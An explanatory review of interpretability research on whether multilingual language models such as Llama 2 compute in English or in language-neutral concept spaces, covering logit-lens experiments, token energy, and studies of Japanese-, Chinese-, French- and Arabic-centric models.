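# English-centric and language-agnostic concept spaces in multilingual language models

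## The question and the parts of a language model it concerns

Most large language models learn by predicting text that is mainly English, yet many can answer in French, Chinese or Estonian. How they do this is a question for interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained neural networks. A model might work out its answer in English and then translate it, or it might work with concepts that belong to no particular language. Researchers have defended both views, and positions between them, since 2024.

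In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2, a family of openly released models from Meta, four French words, each followed by its Chinese translation, and then a fifth French word, *fleur*, with its translation left blank. The correct continuation is 花 ("flower"). Neither the prompt nor the answer contains any English. The question is what the model represents internally between reading *fleur* and producing 花.

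The popular answer is English. Wendler and colleagues cite a 2023 ERR News article that says the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". This is somewhat plausible, since translating a prompt into English before giving it to a model can improve the answer. A model that did the same internally could apply what it learned from large amounts of English text to languages it has seen little of. If models do work this way, English vocabulary, grammar and metaphor may influence what they write in other languages. Otherwise, their competence in languages with hardly any training text needs another explanation.

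### From prompt to answer

A model receives its prompt as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, including 花. For each token in the prompt, the model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, and then revises it in a series of layers. The smallest Llama 2 has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called the hidden state at that layer.

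A layer does not replace the hidden state. It computes an update and adds it:

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $j$, and $f_j$ is the layer's computation, which uses position $i$ and all positions before it. Within $f_j$, attention brings in information from the earlier positions, and a feed-forward network transforms the result. Researchers call the sequence of hidden states at one position the residual stream. Because every layer adds to the stream, layer 10's contribution remains at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it.

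The last position in the *fleur* prompt holds only an opening quotation mark. Its hidden state starts as the vector for that mark and must become one from which the model can predict 花. All information about flowers, and about the answer having to be Chinese, must come from earlier positions.

To make the prediction, the model multiplies the final hidden state by the unembedding matrix $U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product $z = Uh$ gives each token a score, and the score is high when the hidden state points in much the same direction as that token's row. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

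$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

A token whose score is 2 higher than another's comes out about 7.4 times as probable, since $e^2 \approx 7.4$.

Hidden states have the same shape at every layer, so a researcher can also apply $U$ to a hidden state from a middle layer and see which tokens score highest. This method is called the logit lens, and Wendler and colleagues used it to get "flower" from the middle layers. But a hidden state can also contain components that barely change any token's score. The lens misses these components, though later layers may depend on them, and much of the argument over how to interpret the "flower" result is about this limitation.

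The remaining element is the training mixture, the share of each language in the text the model learned from. Meta's report, *Llama 2* (2023), puts English at 89.70% of the training documents, French at 0.16% and Chinese at 0.13%. Another 8.38% had no identifiable language, partly because it included program code, so English makes up about 98% of the documents that the classifier could assign to a language. A model trained on a mixture like this is English-centric. Llama 2 still saw a fair amount of Chinese. Wendler and colleagues estimate 2.6 billion tokens out of two trillion, assuming that Chinese documents are about as long in tokens as the rest.

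Most developers don't publish the mix of languages in their training data. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimated this mix for newer models by having each one generate 100,000 sequences from only a start marker and identifying the language of each sequence. The estimate for Llama 3.1 was 92.3% English. Qwen 3, from a Chinese developer, was estimated at 73.4% English and 22.8% Chinese, and the Japanese model LLM-jp-3 at 63.4% English and 36.4% Japanese. English accounts for only 43.0% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The method reproduced the published ranking of languages for Llama 2 fairly well (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two model sizes). This supports the order of the languages more than the exact percentages, and a difference of two or three points between models may mean nothing. Still, even the models people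 describe as Chinese or Japanese seem to have learned from more English than any other language.

### Four accounts of what happens in between

According to the lexical pivot account, the model first forms the English word "flower" and then translates it into Chinese. If so, the middle layers should single out an English word, and the model should be liable to lose any distinction that English doesn't make. French, for example, has *rive* for a riverbank and *banque* for a financial bank. Both can be translated as "bank", so a model that kept only that English word could not choose between 岸 and 银行. In a looser version of the account, the model carries extra information alongside the English word. The test can't rule this version out, but it is hard to distinguish from the view that Wendler and colleagues prefer.

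They propose an English-biased concept space. A concept space is a region of hidden-state space in which vectors are arranged by meaning, whatever word the model is going to output. All languages share it, but after so much English training, the vector for the concept FLOWER lies closer to the output row for "flower" than to the row for 花. The logit lens would therefore show "flower" even though the model had never selected an English word to translate from. English is still a pivot here, but in "a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense". If this account is right, hidden states in the middle layers should contain much that has no bearing on the next token, and the bias towards English should be smaller in models trained on less English.

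A third possibility is a shared concept space with no privileged language. FLOWER would then lie no closer to English than to other languages the model knows well, and the middle layers should show no steady preference for English words. The later layers should work as well with a hidden state from a Korean prompt as with one from an English prompt. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) found strong support for a shared space using activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. This result does not settle whether the space favors English, because an English-biased space is also shared, and Dumas and colleagues present their findings as consistent with those of Wendler and colleagues.

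Finally, a model may have several latent languages, and the one it uses may depend on the target language. A model trained on plenty of both English and Japanese might use Japanese as an intermediate step when answering in Chinese, and English when answering in French. If so, changing only the target language should change which language appears in the middle layers. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, summarise a different proposal from earlier work, in which the dominant language of the training text becomes the model's default for reasoning. Each model would then have one internal language, English for Llama 2 and Chinese for a Llama with enough additional Chinese training.

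Finding "flower" in the middle layers of Llama 2 therefore does little to show which account is right. It is what we would expect from either a lexical pivot or an English-biased concept space. It also fits the account with several latent languages, because a model whose training data is 0.13% Chinese may have no serious alternative to English. It is hard to explain only if the model has a shared space without a privileged language, and a defender of that account can reply that it was about models with more balanced training. Distinguishing the accounts requires intervening on hidden states and testing models with other training mixtures. The question was still unsettled in September 2026, when *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reviewed both work suggesting that English may act as an intermediate space and work suggesting that models encode language and concept separately.

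### What "language-agnostic" can mean

Some of the disagreement is about what "language-agnostic" means. Researchers use the term for a representation that has any one of at least three properties, none of which guarantees the others.

The most demanding property is that hidden states carry no information about language. If this held, a classifier given only the hidden states could not tell French from Chinese. In their survey *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser (2024) note that this is a stronger requirement than even strict similarity between translations, and they object that a model needs some language-specific information. The objection is fair, because a model about to output 花 must encode somewhere that *fleur* would be wrong.

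Llama 3.2 1B, a small recent relative of Llama 2, does not have this property. Martins and Dunn took 400,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and averaged each sentence's hidden states into one vector per layer. They then averaged these vectors for each language and checked which language's average was nearest to each sentence. In the first, eighth and last of the model's 16 layers, at least 98% of sentences were nearest to their own language's average. The clusters overlapped somewhat more in the middle layer but never merged. Martins and Dunn conclude that linguistic information dominates content in every layer, but this test cannot establish that. Averaging over so many sentences cancels out differences in their content, so a small but consistent offset for each language would be enough to produce these scores. The test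 also cannot show whether later layers use the offset.

A weaker property is that concept and language can vary independently. Dumas and colleagues write out a simple case, in which the hidden state for a concept $C$ in a language $\ell$ is a sum

$$z_{C^\ell} = z_C + z_\ell$$

and the two terms lie in subspaces at right angles to each other. Replacing the French term with the Chinese one leaves FLOWER untouched, and replacing FLOWER with LEMON leaves the language untouched. On the rival hypothesis, concept and language are entangled, so that altering one alters the other. A language classifier would succeed perfectly on the sum above, simply by reading $z_\ell$. The result from Martins and Dunn is therefore no evidence against independence, though people may be tempted to read it that way.

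The last property is interchangeability, which means that whatever uses the representations can treat those from different languages alike. Hämmerl and colleagues define it for classifiers. A classifier that has learned a task from English representations should also find the relevant patterns in French ones. They contrast this with two standards based on distance. Under weak alignment, the Chinese word nearest to *fleur* is its translation, 花. Under strong alignment, 花 must also be nearer to *fleur* than any other French word is, including *neige*, "snow". Strong alignment is hard to reach, partly because languages divide up meanings differently. Hämmerl and colleagues conjecture that transfer needs much less, only a linear projection of the representations in which the features relevant to the task outweigh the language component. If they are right, two vectors can be far apart and still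 be interchangeable for a given purpose.

Neither interchangeability nor independence guarantees the other. A classifier that sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable might work across languages even if the hidden state did not separate finer shades of meaning from the language they came from. A model could also store concept and language in separate terms and still have later layers that handle an unfamiliar $z_\ell$ badly. The absence of language information does not show that any concept has survived, since the hidden state could have lost both. Interchangeability is the most useful sense for the dispute over Llama 2, because it concerns what the model can do with a concept from any language and allows the hidden state to contain information about the concept's original language.

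### What "thinking" refers to

Researchers and headline writers often ask which language a model thinks in. In the dispute over *fleur* and 花, "thinking" means the hidden states a model computes between reading the prompt and predicting the next token. No one observes the language of these states directly. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) treats this latent language as a quantity that a method estimates, and notes that a hidden state can lie among the typical states of one language yet decode into words of another.

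Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and some authors call this "thinking". *HealMed* (2026), an evaluation of models on medical questions, examines the language of thought in these written traces. The model HuatuoGPT-o1-72B produced nine traces for Japanese, seven mainly in Japanese and two mainly in English, while its seven traces for Thai were all mainly in English. These traces are output, and the model chooses each token by running through all its layers, so the question about *fleur* applies to every word of a trace. The language of a trace is also easy to change. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), the experimenters steered it by translating a short opening phrase, "Okay, the user is asking", into the language they wanted and placing it where the written thinking begins. A model that writes its reasoning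 in Thai may or may not pass through English in its middle layers.

### Earlier work on encoder models

The idea of a shared space predates the work on Llama 2. It comes from encoder models, which turn text into vectors for another program to classify or search, and do not write text themselves. The best-studied is multilingual BERT, or mBERT, which covers 104 languages. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2019), in *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?*, split its representations into a language-specific and a language-neutral component. The neutral component was good enough to match words and sentences with their translations, but not to judge the quality of a machine translation. *Cross-neutralising* (2020) describes a simple way to make the split, which is to subtract from each vector the average vector of its language. This makes language identification much worse and retrieval of translated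 sentences better, as one would expect if language were largely a removable offset. In *LAReQA* (2020), a test that requires a model to pick answers from a pool of many languages, mBERT showed strong alignment for only some pairs of languages. Wendler and colleagues summarise the evidence on encoders as pointing to language-specific early layers followed by a language-agnostic space. These studies made a shared space in Llama 2 plausible, but an encoder only has to represent the meaning of *fleur*, whereas Llama 2 also has to produce a word in a particular language.

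## English words in the middle layers: the Llama-2 experiments

Llama 2 completes the *fleur* prompt correctly with 花, but its middle layers decode to "flower". Wendler and colleagues found this pattern in all three sizes of the model and for several languages. Much of the later dispute is about how to interpret their measurements.

### The logit lens

Before it makes a prediction, Llama 2 normalises the final hidden state: it rescales the vector to a fixed length and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. It then applies the unembedding matrix $U$. The logit lens puts the hidden state from an earlier layer $j$ through the same steps:

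$$\text{LogitLens}\left(h^{(j)}\right) = \text{softmax}\left(U\,\text{norm}\left(h^{(j)}\right)\right)$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe this as setting all later updates to zero. The final hidden state is $h^{(j)}$ plus whatever the remaining layers add, so the lens gives the prediction the model would make if those layers added nothing. In practice they do add something, and training does not require an intermediate state to make sense without them.

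The logit lens still often gives sensible output from the middle layers. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced it in *interpreting GPT*, using GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After the words "We train GPT-3, an aut", the middle layers favoured the continuation "oreceptor", and later ones favoured "oregressive". The post offers two reasons why the lens works. Each layer adds to its input, which tends to keep the meaning of the coordinates stable from layer to layer. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason guarantees that the lens will work, because a model could rotate its coordinates at every layer and still compute exactly the same answers, and the lens would then produce nonsense.

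The same post shows a limitation of the lens, which may not reveal information until long after it is present somewhere in the model. In one text, the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs twice. GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the lens shows the word only in the very last layers. The model either fetched the word from the earlier position very late or held it in a form that the lens could not decode.

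Belrose and colleagues found more serious problems in other models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens often returned the input token as its top prediction in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave some tokens systematically more probability than the final layer did. Averaged over a large sample of text, the lens and final-layer distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, whereas the final predictions of two Pythia models of very different sizes differed by only 0.0068 bits. Their remedy is the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer. Wendler and colleagues chose not to use it because a correction trained to reproduce the final 花 would tend to erase any English in the earlier layers.

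### Prompts with one correct next word

The lens returns tokens, and many tokens belong to more than one language. The token "an", for instance, is common in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues therefore wrote prompts whose next word is obvious and belongs to only one language.

Chinese suits this purpose because Llama 2 has single tokens for many Chinese words. The researchers found 139 such words, mostly nouns, whose English translations are also single tokens. They then translated the list into German, French and Russian, and dropped every word that begins with the same token as its English counterpart. For example, they dropped French *photographier* because it shares the token "photo" with "photograph". This left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words, and excluded many of the words that most resemble English.

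The experiments used three tasks: translation, repetition and cloze. The *fleur* prompt is an example of the translation task, which had 353 prompts for translation into Chinese (120 from German, 118 from French and 115 from Russian). The repetition task has the same layout, but both sides are in the same language, so the model only has to copy the last word. In the cloze task, the model has to supply a missing word. GPT-4 wrote an English sentence for each word, such as one about something people give as a gift and find in gardens. The experimenters then blanked out the word and had the sentence translated. Two solved examples came before each question.

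For every layer, they applied the lens to the hidden state at the last position of the prompt and added up the probability of all tokens that could begin the correct word $w_\ell$ in language $\ell$:

$$P(\text{lang} = \ell) = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{Start}(w_\ell)} P\left(t \mid h^{(j)}\right)$$

For English, the sum includes "flower" and shorter beginnings such as "fl" and "flow", with and without a leading space. For Chinese, it includes 花 and the token for that character's first byte, because Llama 2 can also spell out characters byte by byte. The two languages' probabilities need not add up to 1, and both can be close to zero if the lens assigns most of the probability to an unrelated token. Because the measure includes beginnings, "f" counts as English "flower" even if the full word would have been "fish". This matters little for the Chinese experiments, since both answers have their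 own token.

### English first, then Chinese

In the translation and cloze tasks, the curves have much the same shape for all three model sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). Neither the Chinese word nor its English counterpart gets any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rises sharply and then declines, while that of the Chinese word grows slowly. The two curves eventually cross, and the probability of the Chinese word rises steeply in the last five layers. English also comes first when the answer has to be in German, French or Russian. The correct word in the source language, such as *fleur*, stays at zero throughout.

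Wendler and colleagues also plotted the paths of individual hidden states through the 70B model as it translated from German to Chinese. The two-dimensional plot shows hidden states and answer tokens together, with each state near the tokens to which the lens gives a high probability. The English answers formed one cluster and the Chinese answers another, and the paths passed through the English cluster on their way to the Chinese one. This suggests that a state in the middle layers raises the probability of English words as a group, in addition to the one correct English word. I would not rely on the plot heavily, because reducing 8,192 dimensions to two distorts a lot. The difference between raising the probability of one English word and of many will matter below.

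The exception is Chinese repetition, where Llama 2 copies a Chinese word and the probability of that word rises together with that of its English equivalent, or even faster. In German, French and Russian, English still leads, though less clearly than in the other tasks. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenization is responsible. All the Chinese words are single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. When a language has its own token for a word, the model may rely less on English as an intermediate step.

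The paper's appendix repeats the experiments with the 7B model in Estonian, where only one of 99 words is a single token, and the results fit the tokenization explanation poorly. If tokenization explained the exception, the Estonian results should have resembled the Russian ones. In the copying task they most resembled the Chinese ones, and the Estonian word overtook the English one as early as the intermediate layers. Perhaps Llama 2 has learned many Estonian words so poorly that it can only copy them piece by piece, without reaching a meaning that would lead to the English word. The measure could also score multi-token words too highly, since it counts any token that could start them. Nobody has tested either explanation here, and with so few languages the link to tokenization was only a suggestion.

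Translation into Estonian followed the usual pattern, with English in the middle layers and Estonian at the end, although the model gave the right answer less often. The Estonian cloze task was too hard for the model, and the final layer assigned the right answers a probability of 0%. In the intermediate layers, the lens still decoded to English, and the Estonian answers had a probability slightly above zero. The model may have found some of the answers but failed to put them into Estonian. However, GPT-4 and a translation program had produced the questions, and the scoring did not accept synonyms, so problems with the test may explain some of the failures.

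### Three phases in the largest model

For the 70B model translating into Chinese, Wendler and colleagues added two further measurements. One is the entropy of the lens's output distribution, which measures uncertainty in bits. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the maximum is about 15 bits. An entropy of 1 to 2 bits is equivalent to an even choice among two to four tokens.

The other is token energy, which measures how closely a hidden state lines up with the rows of $U$ in general. For each row $u_t$, one takes the cosine of the angle between the row and the hidden state, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. One squares these cosines and averages them over all $v$ tokens. The last step is to divide by the same average for the rows among themselves:

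$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_t \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_s \sum_t \cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

The published percentages are values of $E$, the square root. At 100%, a hidden state would be as close to the output vectors as they are to one another. A low value means that much of the state points in directions that have little effect on the next token.

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Language favoured by the lens |
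|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits, nearly uniform | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

Wendler and colleagues interpret the layers up to 40 as building a better representation of the input, for example by joining tokens that belong to the same word. In layers 41 to 70, the hidden state lies in the English-biased concept space, near the tokens that could express the concept. It also holds information that no output token expresses, about the context and the language the answer must be in. The last ten layers turn the concept into a word in that language and discard what the prediction no longer needs, which would explain why token energy rises.

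### From low token energy to concepts

In the strictest form of a lexical pivot, the model would complete the English word and then start again from it, as if "flower" were a new input. Token energy counts against this. It is 30% when the model has settled on 花. If the model had settled on "flower" in the same way some layers earlier, one would expect the energy to reach a similar value there, then drop and rise again. Instead it stays near 20% throughout the English phase. Wendler and colleagues take this as evidence for their hypothesis of an English-biased concept space.

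I think this is a good argument against the strict pivot and a weaker one for concepts. One difficulty is that 30% is also low, so even at the end, when the word is certainly determined, most of the hidden state points in directions that hardly affect the scores. This is possible because of the lengths of the vectors. In the 70B model, normalised hidden states have a length of about 90 and the rows of $U$ have an average length of 1.52, so the largest possible score for a typical token is about 137. A cosine of only 0.1, which is an angle of 84 degrees, gives a score of 13.7. If all other tokens scored zero, the token's probability would be more than 95%. So a hidden state can be almost at right angles to "flower" and still give it a high probability. It could contain a fully determined English word as a small component, alongside much other information.

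Token energy also doesn't distinguish the first 40 layers from the next 30. It is about 20% in both, although the account above predicts that the early states are nearly at right angles to the output vectors and that the states in concept space are not. Token energy averages over all 32,000 tokens, so it barely changes when a state moves towards a handful of them. The evidence for a distinct concept phase is the fall in entropy and the correct English words, both of which come from the logit lens.

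In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) examined what the rest of the hidden state contains in the same Llama 2 models. He sorted the directions of the hidden-state space by how strongly $U$ responds to them and studied the weakest 5%. Removing these directions after certain layers did serious damage, mainly because it disrupted attention rather than concepts. An attention head must distribute a fixed amount of attention over earlier positions. When it has nothing useful to fetch, it puts the attention on the first token of the text, which the model marks with a large vector in these weak directions. Cancedda then swapped the components between unrelated texts, which leaves the first token unchanged because it is the same in every text. The sharp dependence on the weakest 5% disappeared. If those directions had held the concept at ordinary positions, replacing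 their contents with those from another text should have been harmful.

This leaves the many directions to which $U$ responds weakly but not negligibly. In the 13B model, Cancedda removed a quarter of all directions after layer 12, choosing less visible ones but keeping the least visible 5%. The average prediction loss rose from 2.47 to 2.74, an increase of roughly 30% in perplexity, the usual measure of a model's uncertainty about the next token. The removed directions evidently contained something useful, but the experiment doesn't show whether it was concepts, grammar or something else, and the texts were all in English. Wendler and colleagues may still be right about where the concepts are, but a low token energy shows only that there is room for them.

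The preference for English may be partly a property of the lens. Cancedda found that the direction to which $U$ responds most strongly tracks token frequency. Frequent tokens in Llama 2 are presumably mostly English, so a hidden state with a large component in that direction would raise English words in general. This bias could account for part of the margin between "flower" and 花, and for the cluster of English words through which the paths run. It can't explain why the lens finds the correct English word, because it would favour "the" over "flower". Belrose and colleagues did not measure the bias of the lens in Llama 2, so its size there is unknown.

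The claim that English dominates the middle layers because of its share of the training data also needs support, since the Llama 2 experiments do not vary that data. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) provides some evidence for it.

The paper looks for directions that separate languages in the hidden states and checks which language's tokens they align with. In models trained on more than 80% English, the alignment was 69.05% for English and 3.90% for Chinese. In models trained on about 20% Chinese, the alignment for Chinese was 16.43%. This is consistent with exposure causing the bias, but the models differ in more than their training text. A direction that separates languages is also not the same as a concept.

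Two further observations make it doubtful that the language of a decoded word is the language of the computation. In *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b*, whose code Wendler and colleagues used, Rimsky (2023) gave the 7B model the English prompt "The capital of Germany is". At layer 11, the lens returned "Metropol" and "град", which both mean "city" in other languages. Relevant English words appeared only at layer 14, and "Berlin" later still. The more natural reading is that the hidden state had come close to the concept CITY and these tokens happened to be nearest, rather than that Llama 2 first translates English questions into Russian. This is only an example, since it comes from a single prompt.

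*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports that the hidden states of Llama 3, a later model from Meta, are often closest to English tokens that fit the input, even when the input is Chinese text, arithmetic or code. Arithmetic contains no foreign words to translate, so its closeness to English must have another source, which could be an English-biased concept space. A defender of the lexical pivot can reply that the model puts arithmetic into English words too.

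### An illustration in two dimensions

An invented example shows how English can appear in the logit lens even if the model never passes through English. Suppose that hidden states have only two coordinates, the first for the concept FLOWER and the second for language, with English negative and Chinese positive. The vocabulary has four tokens: "flower" with output vector (1, −1), 花 with (0.5, 1), an unrelated English word with (0, −1), and an unrelated Chinese word with (0, 1). The bias towards English comes from the first coordinate, which is twice as large for "flower" as for 花. The example follows a sketch by Wendler and colleagues, in which English tokens also have the stronger concept component.

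The hidden state (4, 0) contains the concept and nothing about language. The score of "flower" is 4 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 4, the score of 花 is 2, and the other two words score 0. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 85% for "flower" and 12% for 花. If a later layer adds (0, 2), which means "answer in Chinese", the state becomes (4, 2). The scores of "flower" and 花 swap, and the probability of 花 rises to about 79%.

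| | State (4, 0) | State (4, 2) | State (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "flower" | 85% | 11% | 87% |
| 花 | 12% | 79% | 0.6% |
| unrelated English word | 2% | 0.2% | 12% |
| unrelated Chinese word | 2% | 11% | 0.2% |
| token energy | 50% | 63% | 86% |

The lens would show English first and Chinese later, just as in Llama 2, even though no layer selected the word "flower" or used it in any computation. The English-first pattern alone therefore does not show that the model goes through an English step.

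The last column shows, for comparison, the state (2, −2), which points exactly in the direction of "flower", as one might expect of a model that has chosen the English word. It gives "flower" 87%, which is practically indistinguishable from 85%. The runners-up differ, however, because a pure concept also raises 花, while a chosen English word raises other English words. The results Wendler and colleagues report resemble both cases. The Chinese answer grows slowly while English is still ahead, as in the first column, and the paths run through a whole cluster of English words, as in the last. Llama 2 may hold a concept with some English added to it, or the cluster may come from the preference for frequent tokens.

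By the formula above, the chosen English word has by far the highest token energy in the table, which supports the argument that a completed "flower" should have been visible as a peak. But the energy also rises from 50% to 63% when the Chinese component appears, even though the state has discarded nothing and has only turned towards a direction that more of the output vectors share. The rise in the last ten layers of Llama 2 therefore doesn't prove that the model is discarding information. And if the state (2, −2) had a large third coordinate that no token responds to, its energy could be arbitrarily low.

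### Older models, single words and what the lens leaves out

Wendler and colleagues limit their claims to Llama 2, released in 2023, though a check on Mistral-7B gave consistent results. Later studies found similar patterns in other models. *OpenSeal* (2026) ran the Chinese cloze task on training checkpoints of two 7-billion-parameter models. Layer 20 leaned weakly and unsteadily towards English, layer 24 showed a pronounced English phase across checkpoints, and deeper layers moved towards Chinese. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) found an English default in the middle layers of three newer models, using a different method. However, Bayazit and colleagues found that the raw logit lens attributes more English to hidden states than other methods do.

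The tasks are also narrow. Every answer is one word, usually a noun, and the examples in the prompt make the required language obvious. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) went somewhat further, using factual questions in Chinese. It identified the languages of the ten tokens that the lens ranked highest at each layer, without using a list of correct answers. English dominated the middle-to-upper layers of Llama 2, while BLOOM, which was trained on more varied text, showed a more diverse mix of languages. These questions still required only short factual answers. A model writing a paragraph has to choose word order, word endings and idioms, and "English first" could mean something quite different there.

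The language probabilities are measured at the last position of the prompt, the quotation mark, and not at *fleur*. If Llama 2 converts the French word into a concept or an English word, it may do so at the position of *fleur* and only transfer the result to the quotation mark afterwards. The curves would then show the result arriving, but not how the model produced it.

Wendler and colleagues acknowledge that the components the lens misses enter their lens-based analysis only as noise. Newer versions of the lens reduce part of this problem. For example, the Jacobian lens in Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* corrects for changes of coordinates between layers. But it still returns a list of tokens, so a concept with no good word in the vocabulary would remain hard to find.

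## Models whose middle layers decode to Japanese, Chinese or several languages

A model with a second strong language is a better test than Llama 2 of whether English is a necessary step. If translating *fleur* to 花 requires English, "flower" should also appear in the middle layers of a Japanese model. A Japanese model should show something else there if the English in Llama 2's middle layers comes from its training text.

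A group based mainly at Kyoto University ran this test and reported it in two versions. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a preprint from August 2024, compared three models on Japanese, French and Chinese. *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), published in the Findings of ACL 2025, extended the comparison to eight non-English-centric models and changed part of the conclusion. The published version supersedes the preprint where the two differ, but the preprint has a simpler design and includes two analyses that the published version drops.

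### Llama 2, Swallow and LLM-jp

The preprint's three models all have 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. Llama 2 is the English-centric baseline. Swallow is Llama 2 trained further (continued pretraining) on 100 billion tokens of text, 90% Japanese and 10% English. LLM-jp-v2.0 was trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens, half English and half Japanese.

Swallow's 90% Japanese share applies only to its continued training from Llama 2, which had already been trained on two trillion tokens. Across both stages, the training data was roughly 86% English and 4% Japanese. Swallow is distinctive because its training on Japanese text came last.

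Zhong and colleagues used 166 test words, each in English, French, Japanese and Chinese, such as "principle", *principe*, 原則 and 原则. They took the Japanese and Chinese words from a database covering both languages and kept only pairs that are written differently. They got the English and French words from GPT-4 and checked them. They used the same three tasks as Wendler and colleagues: translation, repetition and cloze.

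Most of these words need more than one token, so the preprint scores a whole word $w$ with tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ at layer $j$ as a product:

$$P^{(j)}(w) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P^{(j)}\left(x_k \mid \text{prompt}, x_1, \ldots, x_{k-1}\right)$$

Suppose that 原則 takes two tokens. The logit lens gives the probability of 原 at layer 25, say 0.4. The experimenters then append 原 to the prompt, run the model again and read off the probability of 則 at layer 25, say 0.5. The word's score is the product, 0.2. The second token is needed to distinguish Japanese 原則 from Chinese 原则, because both words begin with the same character.

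Unlike Wendler and colleagues' measure, which could score long words too high, the product can score them too low, because every extra token is another chance for a middle layer to give a poor reading. Llama 2 spells many Japanese characters as three separate bytes, so a two-character word can take six tokens. Even if each token scores 0.7, the product is only 0.12. Swallow adds about 11,000 tokens to Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000, and LLM-jp has about 97,000 in total. Some of the extra Japanese in these two models may therefore appear because they need fewer tokens to spell Japanese words. This is probably not the whole explanation, because a larger vocabulary would not make the English words disappear.

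When LLM-jp repeated a Japanese word or filled a gap in a Japanese sentence, Japanese dominated its middle layers and English had almost no probability. On the same tasks, Llama 2's middle layers decoded to English, as they usually do, and Swallow's decoded to both Japanese and English.

On prompts involving neither English nor Japanese, LLM-jp's middle layers gave Japanese considerably more probability than English when the target was Chinese, but favored English when it was French. In Swallow both languages appeared, with English ahead, and in Llama 2 Japanese was negligible. Zhong and colleagues concluded that a model with two latent languages uses the one closer to the target language.

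Unexpectedly, Japanese was stronger in Swallow's middle layers when the model translated from Chinese to French than from French to Chinese. The preprint suggests that Swallow's training text might have contained French–Chinese word pairs, but notes that this is hard to verify.

### Eight models and a part for the source language

The published version groups models by how they acquired their second language and uses one model of each kind for each of four languages.

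| Language | Continued pretraining | Balanced mix from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Swallow 13B (90% Japanese, 10% English) | LLM-jp-3 13B (48.6% Japanese, 45.8% English) |
| Chinese | ChineseLLaMA2 13B (100% Chinese) | Baichuan2 13B (shares undisclosed) |
| French | Claire-Mistral 7B (100% French) | Lucie 7B (32.1% French, 33.3% English) |
| Arabic | SambaLingo-Arabic 7B (75% Arabic, 25% English) | Jais 6.7B (29.4% Arabic, 59.0% English) |

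The percentages for continued pretraining again describe only the extra training. "Balanced" is also a loose description of some of these models. Jais was trained on twice as much English as Arabic, and Baichuan's language shares are not public. Even the figures for LLM-jp-3 are somewhat uncertain, since Takase and Honda estimate that it saw much more English than Japanese. Japanese is a major language for LLM-jp-3 by either set of figures, which is enough for the argument.

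On cloze questions in its own language, a balanced model mostly decoded to that language from the early layers on, with little English. In the models with continued pretraining, the added language also appeared early, but English was stronger in most of them. The difference between Swallow and LLM-jp therefore extends beyond Japanese, at least to Chinese. The French and Arabic evidence is weaker. Lucie sometimes gave English words more probability than French ones, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that some of their English answers are also valid French words. GPT-4 produced the Arabic data, which the researchers could not check.

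For translation, the published version has each model translate from English, French, Chinese and Japanese into each of the same four languages, with a repetition task when source and target are the same. The probability of Japanese rose in the later middle layers when the target was closer to Japanese, as the preprint would suggest, and in the earlier middle layers when the source was closer. Zhong and colleagues call the resulting pattern in balanced models the "Probabilistic Cascade". Probability rises first for a latent language near the source, then for one near the target, and finally for the target itself. A French-to-Chinese translation would therefore show English, then Japanese, then Chinese. Baichuan2 showed the same pattern, with Chinese in place of Japanese.

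The source language could also explain Swallow's odd result, without any need for hidden word pairs. When the target was French, the source was Chinese, and a Chinese source makes Japanese more likely in the earlier layers.

These experiments leave it unclear what "closer" means. Chinese and Japanese are unrelated languages, but they share characters and many words, and English and French share an alphabet and many words. Korean resembles Japanese in grammar but not in script, so it would have helped separate grammatical similarity from written similarity, but neither version included it. The safest reading is that "closer" here means having more similar written words.

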